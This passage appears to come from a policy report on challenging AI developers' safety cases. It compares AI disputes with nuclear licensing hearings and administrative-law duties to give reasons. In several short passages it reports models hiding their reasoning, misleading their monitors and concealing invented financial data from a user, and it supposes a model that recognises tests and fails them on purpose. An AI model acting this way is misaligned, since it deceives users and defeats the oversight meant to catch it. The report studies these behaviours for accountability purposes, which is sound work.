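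### Deep Think and Grok

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, describes two similar disputes, including one with Google. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

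xAI had set an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week after publishing that rule it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts by itself, as coding models often do.

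OpenAI, Google and xAI each argued that the rule didn't cover the model in question, because it lacked autonomy, was an old model in a new mode, or wrote code. None of them disputed the published figures. A framework leaves room for this defence unless it defines its scope as precisely as its thresholds. In a safety case, the company would have to argue that the model is safe enough even if the rule doesn't apply.

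### A reader who mostly agreed

thezvi's criticism of Anthropic's first Risk Report concerned the argument itself. thezvi accepted that the company's tests had found no dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, but objected that a model able to hide such goals would produce the same clean result.

He was convinced that Opus 4.6 could not hide them, so he doubted this step less than METR did, which had seen withheld evidence. He also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk of sabotage, but expected to stop finding such arguments strong before Anthropic did.

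thezvi's post also contains the nearest thing in these disputes to a mistaken challenge. He had objected that reports published every three to six months could not keep up with new models. Once he understood that Anthropic would also assess what had changed with each release, he wrote that the arrangement made much more sense. He still doubted that the people deciding on releases would act on what the reports contained.

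An earlier misunderstanding was largely OpenAI's fault. In December 2024, thezvi drafted a review of OpenAI's system card for o1, the successor to o1-preview, then discovered that OpenAI had mostly not tested the version it released. He says in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that he had to rewrite the post and lost several hours. In the *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI had warned only that exact figures for the released model "may vary slightly", so a critic who hadn't noticed the problem would have drawn detailed conclusions about the wrong model.

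### The six disputes compared

| Dispute | Company's claim | Step attacked | Published detail that made it possible | Response and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | It can't meaningfully help a novice make a weapon | Test scores show that it lacks the skills | OpenAI's scores and the test creators' expert scores | Already released; later tests included expert scores |
| Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | The honesty limit doesn't apply | Coding models are exempt | A numerical limit and a score above it | xAI released the model anyway |
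| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | It doesn't need misalignment safeguards | No evidence of autonomy means no autonomy | OpenAI's admission that it had no robust test | OpenAI disputed the breach; no change to the release |
| Deep Think, 2026 | Earlier evaluations cover the update | It is the same model | The jump in its puzzle score | Google cited further tests; no change to the release |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, 2026 | Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goals | Clean tests show good goals | Four separately stated claims | Already released; no change |
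| Hugging Face models, 2026 | OpenAI had not rated them Critical | The attack falls short of the definition | The published definition | No direct answer; OpenAI later rated Astra Critical |

Six selected cases can't establish a rate. Critics publish the objections they think are good, and three of the six come from one watchdog group's account of its own work. If a developer quietly fixed a weak argument after a private complaint, the case would not appear here.

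The cases suggest that criticism is more precise when it uses a number or definition the company committed to beforehand, as the sharpest objections did. OpenAI had not fully written out its reasoning about o1-preview, but it published enough scores for Righetti to reconstruct that reasoning, and he gave the company credit for this. Anthropic stated its claims separately, which helped thezvi in much the same way.

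### Warnings without a published argument

In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, some models had hidden how they reached their answers or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and were difficult or at times impossible to control in tests. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought they could fix the problems.

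The staff probably know far more than Righetti or the Midas Project did. But a reader can't tell which models they meant, how often the models misled their monitors, or what the companies had concluded from the same tests. So the companies could reply only in general terms, with statements that could be true whether or not the staff were right. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even at a cost.

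Outsiders also have little to challenge when a developer says nothing about safety testing. The system card for V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* could criticise the omission but not the tests, because outsiders had no way to know whether DeepSeek had run any.

In September OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving, partly so that outsiders could assess the risks. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user, Hürriyet Daily News reported. OpenAI said the reports did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred. A critic can use them to refute a claim that OpenAI's models never behave this way, but would need the number of runs to dispute a claim that they do so rarely enough.

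### Effects on decisions

None of the six disputes is known to have stopped or delayed a release. In five, the model was already available when the criticism appeared, usually because the company had published the relevant document or score with the model. The sixth dispute concerned the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused some training that summer and strengthened its safeguards, but the attack on another company was reason enough to do so even without criticism.

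The warnings also drew attention without being precise. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to delay action until the following year. Testimony from the employees might supply the details others need to check the warnings.

The clearest change to a rule came from OpenAI's own reading of its framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI promised that future versions of the framework would require the disputed safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. That would settle the ambiguity in the company's favour, and a critic repeating the Midas Project's objection would first have to show that the model had long-range autonomy.

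## Public hearings and inquiries in nuclear licensing

Nuclear licensing has sometimes given outsiders a forum where the people responsible for a safety argument have to answer questions about it. By contrast, nobody could make OpenAI reply when Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where its safeguards were for the models that had broken into Hugging Face.

Such a forum can add four things to a published document. *Standing* is the right to take part. In the United States, an outsider with standing can become an intervenor, a party that may raise issues and present evidence. *Disclosure* gives the parties papers that a company or regulator had not published. *Cross-examination* lets a critic question a witness and follow up an evasive answer. For example, a critic who doubts the forecast of 100 attacks a year in Kestrel's safety case could ask the forecasters, under oath, what other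 figures they had considered. Finally, the decision-maker issues a *reasoned ruling* on the objections.

### A failed test and a thirty-day notice

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). In the spring of 1971, Dan Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, noticed that the AEC had given the public thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts. He persuaded the MIT-based Union of Concerned Scientists to intervene, and it filed its petition hours before the deadline. The fullest account is *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written soon after the hearings, which Princeton posted online in 2019. It is openly sympathetic to the intervenors but quotes the transcript at length.

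The group soon heard about disappointing tests in Idaho. Radioactive products in a reactor's fuel keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel may melt. In late 1970 the AEC's testing station had tested a small model of such a system, and steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail, but the result contradicted the computer programs designers used to predict that real systems would work.

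In June 1971 the AEC issued "Interim Criteria" for emergency cooling, which every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet. The scientists, who knew little about reactor engineering, looked for a weak step in the calculations and found the AEC's assumption that the core would keep its shape during an accident. In experiments at the AEC's own Oak Ridge laboratory, fuel rods had swollen, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted maximum. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, calculated from these data that about 85 per cent of the rods could swell enough to block most of a cooling channel. An Oak Ridge manager told the AEC that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of their accuracy.

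### Questioning the AEC's experts

At Pilgrim, the plant's owner replied that its reactor met the Interim Criteria. Ford then raised the issue in the case of Indian Point 2, a reactor on the Hudson River. In December 1971, the board hearing that case told the AEC that it had serious questions about the criteria. According to *Nader v. Ray*, a later court case, the AEC had already announced a national hearing on whether to keep or change them.

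Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, eighteen electricity companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which the Union of Concerned Scientists did the technical work. The AEC's own employees sat on the board. The AEC first wanted the hearing to be advisory, but after negotiations it agreed to base its decision on the evidence presented there. It refused to let the intervenors subpoena documents or witnesses.

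The hearing opened in January 1972 with a dispute over whether Ford, who had never studied physics at college, could question witnesses. The board let him do so provisionally. Under threat of a lawsuit, the AEC released most of the internal memos the intervenors wanted. In one, written weeks before the criteria came out, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the AEC's staff warned that the performance of emergency cooling "cannot be defined with sufficient assurance" to provide a clear basis for licensing.

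The intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked the task force that had written the cooling criteria whether any of its members could not personally support the official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that cooling systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown if one variable in the computer programs were 20 per cent lower. Other witnesses said an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. Stephen Hanauer, the head of the task force, disagreed with Lauben about the danger, but when Cherry asked him which of the two understood the subject better, he said Lauben did.

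P. L. Rittenhouse, who had worked on the fuel rod experiments, gave bland written testimony, but under questioning he sharply criticised the criteria and read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his concerns. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, admitted that the AEC's reactor division had made his laboratory cut almost everything it had written about what the failed tests meant for emergency cooling. Milton Shaw, who ran the division, defended the cuts as keeping speculation out of reports. He also testified that the criteria were adequate but could not name any of the documents he had consulted.

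The official case for the criteria included none of this. A reader could have disputed its calculations, as Kendall did, but could not have known how many of the AEC's specialists agreed with him. The industry's lawyers cross-examined Kendall for nearly two weeks without seriously damaging his argument. He readily conceded that the Oak Ridge experts knew more than he did, but told the hearing that their difficulty was "that they are not heard."

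Speaking out could put a person's job at risk. Rosen lost his post as a branch chief in the month the hearing opened, and Haire lost his after testifying, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

### What the core cooling hearings changed

On 28 December 1973 the AEC's commissioners adopted criteria that closely followed a proposal by their regulatory staff. The new criteria were slightly stricter than the Interim Criteria and filled some of the gaps that witnesses had exposed. The staff thought that some reactors might have to run at up to 20 per cent below full power until their owners improved the cooling systems, though others doubted it. Most of the manufacturers had wanted weaker criteria. Kendall called the changes largely "cosmetic", because nobody had yet done the experiments needed to show that emergency cooling would work.

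In autumn 1972, without waiting for the result, the AEC told its local boards to disregard emergency cooling and go ahead with licensing seventeen new plants. The national hearing had given the objection much more publicity, but had also removed it from the local cases, where it could have delayed a licence. Kendall concluded that this removal had been the AEC's main purpose.

The effect on the AEC itself may have been greater. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned soon afterwards. The chapter attributes this partly to pressure from the intervenors and partly to the change of leadership. In 1975 the AEC was disbanded and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work, which separated regulation from the promotion of nuclear power.

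### Windscale, 1977

British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) wanted to build a plant, THORP, at Windscale on the Cumbrian coast to separate reusable uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The government appointed a judge, Mr Justice Parker, to hold a public inquiry. *The Windscale Inquiry* (Parker, 1978) reports that he sat for 100 days and heard 146 witnesses, all under oath. *After Parker*, a review by Greenhalgh, a former director of the British Nuclear Forum, reports BNFL's count that the objectors' cases took up 40 of those days and BNFL's own took up 30.

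The objectors had no finished safety argument to challenge, because THORP's design was still "at the conceptual stage". Parker wrote that nobody could make a real assessment of its accident risks. He therefore made findings only on whether BNFL could build such a plant to tolerable standards and whether regulators could hold it to them, not on whether THORP itself was safe. Holding the inquiry early meant that the plant could still be refused, but it left the regulator to examine the detailed safety argument after the public inquiry had ended.

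A BNFL manager put the chance of a serious loss of cooling in a waste tank at 1 in a million years, after giving 1 in 100,000 in his written statement. The judge, Parker, admitted that he didn't know how accurate the figure was or how anyone had arrived at it. He relied instead on the tanks' spare cooling circuits, their four sources of water and three of electricity, and the 9 to 31 hours that staff would have before a tank boiled. An outsider can check these claims, although a critic could still ask whether the backups might all fail together.

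Parker also ordered new measurements where the parties disagreed about facts. When an objector suggested that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had contaminated lakes that supplied Manchester, technicians took samples and found no tritium above the detection limit. Tests on potatoes grown with seaweed on the Isle of Man showed that a person would have to eat 30 tonnes of them a day to reach the maximum permitted dose of plutonium. Both results favoured BNFL, and they settled questions that people could otherwise have argued about in the newspapers for years.

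The scrutiny also found problems on the official side. An expert from the National Radiological Protection Board admitted a mistake in the method of a paper on cancer deaths among Windscale's workers. Parker himself noticed a legal imbalance that none of the objectors had spotted. An operator had a legal right to a hearing before the government tightened the operator's limits on radioactive discharges, but local authorities had no right to one before the government relaxed them.

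Parker recommended that THORP go ahead without delay, and the House of Commons backed the plant by 186 votes to 56 and then by 224 to 80. Hansard (1978) records that the government immediately accepted 12 of his other recommendations and that BNFL agreed to take the removal of radioactive krypton into account in the design.

Before the report came out, the lawyer for Friends of the Earth had praised the inquiry's integrity. Afterwards the group accused Parker of "a marked asymmetry of judgement", and 17 of the objectors' witnesses wrote to *The Times* that he had misunderstood, misrepresented, distorted or ignored their evidence. Greenhalgh replies that a judge has to prefer one side's evidence to the other's, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint that the judge got the evidence wrong. A reasoned ruling does at least let a witness point to the paragraph where she thinks the judge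 made the mistake.

### Sizewell B, 1983 to 1985

The inquiry into Sizewell B, a power station on the Suffolk coast, sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1986). A year after the last sitting, the inspector was still writing his report, which he hoped to deliver that September. By then the inquiry had cost about £3.2 million to run, and the Central Electricity Generating Board, which wanted to build the station, had agreed to pay £2.3 million of that. These figures exclude what the parties spent on their own cases.

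The station went ahead. In *Meeting of closed minds*, the economist John Kay (2001) notes that the inquiry heard 195 witnesses and received more than 4,000 letters of objection, but he still considers its conclusion wrong. The inquiry sat more than three times as long as Parker's, yet it did not produce a result that everyone could accept.

### Getting an objection admitted in the United States

Anyone who wants to contest a US reactor licence today must show standing, usually by explaining how the licence could harm them, for example because they live near the plant. They must also submit at least one admissible contention, a specific statement of what they dispute in the application, and show that it is supported by facts or expert opinion and matters to the licensing decision. They generally may not use the case to challenge the NRC's own regulations.

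If the same rules applied to Kestrel, the objection "the model is dangerous" would fail. "C8 is false, because the developer ran 100 trials on each of only 30 networks" would have a good chance, since it identifies a claim, gives a fact and undermines the top-level conclusion. The critic could write it only because the developer had published its test plan. If a regulator had fixed the limit of 1 in 10 million by rule, the critic could not argue in this case that it was too lenient.

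These requirements can exclude most of what intervenors want to discuss. In one case from 1971, when the AEC still ran the system, intervenors raised 31 contentions about radiation and safety. The board rejected 17 as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit, and the intervenors dropped three. The board treated ten as challenges to AEC regulations or to the cooling criteria, and sent the remaining one to a hearing. A single case can't show how often boards admit contentions today, but it shows that people with a right to intervene may get a hearing on very few of their concerns.

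### Faster hearings in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to finish licensing within 12 to 18 months. The NRC acknowledges that its hearings have historically taken much longer. It completed a first, limited set of procedural changes in November 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2025).

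On 3 March 2026 the NRC proposed a much larger change that would let it complete most contested hearings in 8 to 14 months. Firm deadlines would replace non-binding milestones, and boards would start hearing evidence soon after admitting a contention, without waiting for NRC staff to finish reviewing the application, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines* (2026) reports that boards would also rule on standing separately and sooner, and that the time for filing contentions would depend on the application's complexity. The tests for standing and contentions would stay essentially the same, according to another law firm, Pillsbury (2026).

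An earlier hearing would give intervenors one advantage, since the staff could still consider their objections in the review. But intervenors would have to prepare their case without the finished review, and in 1972 their best material came from the regulator's own specialists.

The NRC has also changed the hearings that the law requires for certain licences. Its final rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), took effect on 15 May. An accompanying policy statement emphasises early public participation and streamlined procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

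### The case against hearings

Greenhalgh objects that American intervenors used courtroom techniques to delay licences indefinitely, and repeats a claim that public hearings had contributed nothing substantial to nuclear safety. His source for that claim dates from 1971, before the core cooling hearings began. He has better evidence for the delaying tactics. Irving Like, a lawyer for an environmental group, advised in 1971 that each day of a hearing should be "a dramatic and suspenseful event" and that even a losing case was worth fighting because of the publicity.

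Legal time limits are one way to limit delay. By law, Britain's Planning Inspectorate had six months to examine Sizewell C, the station planned next to Sizewell B. It held about a week of open hearings and 15 hearings on specific issues, according to Walberswick Parish Council's *Planning Inspectorate completes its work on Sizewell C*, and received 4,204 documents. That is about 23 documents a day, including weekends. A deadline shortens the hearings but doesn't reduce the number of documents, so it favours those who can afford more people to read them.

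The people who hold the hearing may also have little say in the result. Keating reports in *Business Secretary gives green light to Sizewell C nuclear project* that the inspectors did not recommend approval and the minister overruled them. The seventeen American plants are a worse example, since the AEC went ahead before there was a result. Even so, a minister who rejects a published recommendation has to do so openly, and a critic who later goes to court can use the record.

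Unequal resources are harder to fix. Parker was satisfied that the objectors at Windscale had between them covered every issue. But he thought it was in the public interest for someone to present a full case against such a project, and warned that the expense might prevent objectors from doing so again. Two of the groups doubted they could afford another such inquiry. Parker made no recommendation about funding and left the problem to others.

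Intervenor funding would pay for some of the objectors' experts and lawyers. The electricity board's £2.3 million for Sizewell B is a partial precedent, because an applicant that pays for the hall and the inspector could also pay for the objectors' experts. Critics could reasonably worry that this would subsidise the tactics that Like recommended. A hearing board could limit that risk by releasing money only for contentions it has already admitted. Someone independent of the applicant would have to choose the recipients, for the same reason that a developer should not choose its own reviewer.

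### Adapting hearings to AI models

Suppose a hearing had begun when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and lasted eight months, the shortest time the NRC expects for an ordinary contested case. Anthropic would have released at least four newer models before the hearing ended. Hearings on AI models would therefore have to work differently from nuclear ones. The three adaptations below are inferences from the nuclear cases.

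**Hearings on a recurring argument** would examine a step that appears in many safety cases, such as the inference from clean test results to the absence of hidden goals, which both METR and thezvi disputed in Anthropic's reports. A panel could spend several months questioning developers' staff and outside experts, then rule on what evidence the step needs. Each later safety case would have to show that it meets the ruling. The core cooling hearings did something similar for reactors, but they also show the main danger, which is that developers have a strong reason to welcome a long hearing if they can keep relying on the disputed step until the panel rules. The panel would need the power to impose limits in the meantime, such as more monitoring or a smaller group of users. It would also have to reopen the question when models change enough, for example if they become much better at recognising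 tests.

**Short written rounds** could cover what is new in a particular model. Critics might have five days to submit objections of up to two pages, each naming a numbered claim and giving evidence against it. The developer would then have three days to answer, and a panel three more to rule. Because language models can write thousands of plausible objections overnight, the panel would need an admission test at least as strict as the NRC's. The panel should also set aside one day to question the developer's staff in person, because no one would have learned of Rittenhouse's 28 colleagues from his written testimony alone.

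**Review after release** would suit small updates, where a delay is likely to do more harm than it prevents. It would not work for a model with openly released weights, because nobody can withdraw them. Other models would be hard to withdraw because customers soon come to depend on them. The core cooling chapter warned that by about 1976 the country might need its new reactors too much to shut them down, even after a major accident. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving a model for, say, 90 days and letting the approval lapse unless the developer has answered every admitted objection. Any delay would then hurt the developer, whereas in 1972 the delay did not hurt the reactor owners once the AEC resumed licensing.

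## Who must give reasons and answer objections

Administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies, usually requires a nuclear regulator to explain its ruling on an objection. Courts have spent decades deciding what counts as an adequate explanation. Their tests cover problems that critics of AI developers also meet: justifications that change when challenged, objections that go unanswered, and documents written to support decisions already made.

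None of these tests applies to a private company, but we can try them on Kestrel, the imaginary AI model, to see what would happen if its developer had the duties of a public agency.

### The American tests

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, issued an order that treated those shares differently from everyone else's because it thought earlier court decisions on the duties of trustees required this. The Supreme Court held that they did not. It also refused to uphold the order on the basis of the SEC's expertise, because the SEC had not relied on that expertise when it acted. A court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

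Suppose Kestrel's developer approves the release because of its 3,000 failed trials. A critic shows that the 30 test networks are too few (doubt D6), and the developer replies that its monitoring would catch any attack. Under *Chenery*, the developer could not defend its decision with this later rationale. It would have to make a new decision based on its monitoring, and critics could challenge that argument too. It might still approve the release. In *Chenery*, the SEC reissued essentially the same order with better reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

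In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court required regulators to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The regulators had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Most manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, so the regulators doubted the rule would do much good. They failed the Court's test because doubts about detachable belts were no reason to give up on airbags, and they had not considered requiring airbags alone.

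For Kestrel, the connection fails at R3, the step from 30 simulated networks to real attackers. The airbag example also raises the question of why the developer rejected a release to a few hundred vetted customers. The developer argues in its safety case that releasing the model to all registered customers is safe enough, but never explains why it rejected the narrower release.

Agencies that make rules must also "consider and respond to significant comments", as the Court put it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency had designed a plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state borders, assuming that 23 states would take part. Commenters asked whether the agency's reasoning would still hold if some states dropped out. The Court put enforcement on hold because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned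 answer.

In safety-case terms, the agency had left a defeater open. Kestrel's developer did the same with D5, the doubt that the model recognised the tests and failed on purpose. A statement that the developer had "carefully considered all feedback" would not be enough. The developer could ignore objections that would change nothing even if they were right, including most of those a language model can write overnight. But for agencies, a court decides afterwards which comments were significant, and Wagner found that this uncertainty pushes them to answer everything at enormous length.

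### Pretext and the real reason for a release

A well-supported argument can still fail if it was not the reason for the decision. In 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

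In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the evidence could reasonably have supported adding a citizenship question to the census. It sent the decision back anyway because the stated reason appeared to be contrived. It held that agencies must give genuine reasons "that can be scrutinized by courts and the interested public".

Suppose Kestrel's board decides on 1 March to match a rival's launch, and the safety team finishes its case on 20 March. The safety case would be a pretext even if every claim in it were true. Refuting it would not change the decision, because the board never relied on it. If the board had discussed the same evidence on 1 March and the team only wrote it up afterwards, the delay would matter much less. In a 2020 immigration case, the Court similarly let agencies explain their original reasons more fully but not replace them without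 making a new decision.

Outsiders would struggle to tell these two situations apart. The challengers in the census case obtained internal emails through a lawsuit. A developer could help by publishing a cryptographic hash of the safety case before the board meets. This would prove that the document existed by then, though not that any director had read it.

Boards also have legitimate reasons for a release that are unrelated to safety, such as helping researchers develop drugs or earning revenue the company needs. In the census case, the Court held that judges may not reject a stated reason just because an official might also have had unstated ones. A safety case can therefore omit the benefits without being a pretext, but it becomes one if the benefits decide the matter and the risk estimate is adjusted to fit.

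A fixed limit like Kestrel's 1 in 10 million makes this more tempting, because a board that wants the benefits can get them only by finding that the risk is low. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most powerful AI models, instead defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both.

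This standard makes the trade-off explicit, but it could be far more lenient than Kestrel's limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people. That risk is a thousand times Kestrel's limit, but the expected loss is only 0.1 lives a year. A developer that persuaded its assessor that the model would save ten lives a year through better medicine could claim to pass easily. Critics would then have to dispute the forecast of benefits as well, and the people who face the risk may not be those who benefit.

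A developer could keep the two questions apart by writing a safety case about risk alone and a separate release memo about everything else. If the board accepted a risk above the limit, it would have to say so in the memo and explain what it expected to gain.

### When British and European law requires reasons

English law has no general duty to give reasons. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder challenged how the home secretary set the minimum time they had to serve. The House of Lords held that a duty to give reasons "may in appropriate circumstances be implied", and that fairness required one here. A prisoner who knew only the length of his term had almost no way to find out whether the decision was flawed. Readers of a one-line announcement that a model is safe to release are in a similar position, although each has far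 less at stake.

*Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) extended this reasoning to a planning dispute. Councillors had approved hundreds of homes in a protected landscape, although their own officers had recommended fewer. The Supreme Court thought fairness was particularly likely to require reasons when councillors grant permission "in the face of substantial public opposition and against the advice of officers" for a project that is a major departure from policy. It upheld an order quashing the permission.

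This test would suit AI developers that can't explain every decision in detail. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a colleague writes a dissent report on each frontier reinforcement learning run. By analogy with *Dover*, leaders who went ahead despite serious criticism in the report would owe a fuller explanation than leaders whose critic had found little wrong. A developer might respond by appointing gentler critics, so someone else should choose the critics.

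European Union institutions have a general duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". The EU's courts check whether the reasoning is clear enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for judges to review it. The institution doesn't have to discuss every fact, but it generally can't give its reasons for the first time in court. The European Commission would have to meet this standard if it fined an AI developer, but the developer wouldn't have to meet it when deciding to release a model.

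### Do reasons improve decisions?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives it makes a commitment about later cases. If Kestrel's developer writes that a clean run on 30 networks was enough, it will find it awkward to explain why 60 is not enough for a rival's model, or why ten is enough for its own next model. Schauer also saw this commitment as a drawback, because the person giving the reason can't foresee all those later cases. A developer whose technology changes every few months may have good grounds not to commit itself.

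Psychologists have tested a related claim, that people think better when they expect to explain themselves. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that the effect depends heavily on the timing and the audience. People tend to think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they did. This is another reason not to write a safety case after the decision. It also suggests that reviewers should not let developers know in advance which answer the reviewers hope for.

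Much of the reasoning about AI models will stay secret, but writing it down may still improve decisions. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked on national security, argues that officials who have to justify classified decisions to others inside government can make better decisions and face some constraint. The benefit depends on having readers who are willing to disagree. For an AI developer, these could include an internal critic, an evaluator like METR or a regulator with access to the full case. The public would still have no way to check the argument or contest the decision.

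Reason-giving faces the same main criticisms as safety cases. Lawyers can write a respectable justification for almost any decision, and answering every objection takes time. The duty to give reasons also usually covers action but not inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Food and Drug Administration had refused a request from death row prisoners to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An AI regulator might therefore have to give reasons for stopping a model but not for declining to act against it.

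### How a company could come to owe reasons

A law could create the duty most directly by requiring a licence. The developer would then submit its safety case to a regulator, which would have to defend its approval under tests like those above. A critic who thought D5 had gone unanswered could challenge the regulator in court, if she had standing. Licensing would cause delay, however, and courts would usually defer to the regulator on technical questions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the US Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", and most claims about frontier AI fit that description.

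Contracts could do some of this without a new regulator. A hospital group that buys access to Kestrel could require the developer to keep its safety case up to date, answer objections from a named reviewer within ten days, and accept suspension of the contract if it doesn't. Normally only the parties could enforce these terms, and a customer that depends on the model may prefer not to. Governments are better placed because they buy on a large scale. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would override some state AI laws but preserve state rules on procurement, so a state could presumably still ask for reasons as a condition of buying a model.

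A company could also bind itself by having its board refuse to vote on any release until the board has received the safety case, the dissent report and a written answer to each open doubt. OpenAI already committed in its *Preparedness Framework* to describing how it would "show externally" that its safeguards are sufficient. More recently, it wrote that it would slow or stop systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard". OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept these commitments, and it can change them.

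Publishing such a rule could make it easier to enforce. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a framework promised a written answer to every serious objection before release, a developer that ignored one might face legal action from the state's attorney general. That risk also gives developers a reason to leave the promise out.

### The FRONTIER Act

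Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. For most purposes, it would let developers release models without anyone's permission. Developers would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release that lists their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The report would have to include a way for individuals to contact the developer, but the developer would have no duty to reply.

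Developers would have to publish reasons for their redactions, as in California. A large developer that significantly changed its safety framework would also have 30 days to publish a justification. The duty to justify changes could have helped critics when OpenAI announced that future versions of its framework would narrow the safeguards in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to answer objections from a licensed outside assessor. The exchange in the US House of Representatives text runs as follows:

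1. At least every six months, the assessor reports any weaknesses and recommends corrections to the developer and the Department of Commerce.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes in writing what it has done or will do about them.
3. Within seven more days, the assessor gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes the assessor's report with redactions.

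This is close to the duty to answer that makes a decision contestable, but it mostly benefits the assessor. The bill doesn't require the developer to publish its reply, and it exempts material sent to the department from freedom of information requests, so the public could read an objection without ever seeing the answer. Members of the public could also report serious incidents to the department, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

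The commerce secretary could order a suspension of a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to give the facts and principal reasons in writing and state what would end the order. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

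Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for getting gaps fixed before a catastrophe is imminent. This matters for Kestrel because D5 and D6 refuted the argument that the model is safe without showing that it is dangerous. If the developer had to prove safety, Kestrel would stay off the market until the company repaired its case. But if the government had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, Kestrel would stay on sale, because even a complete refutation of the safety case would not give the secretary grounds to act.

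### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

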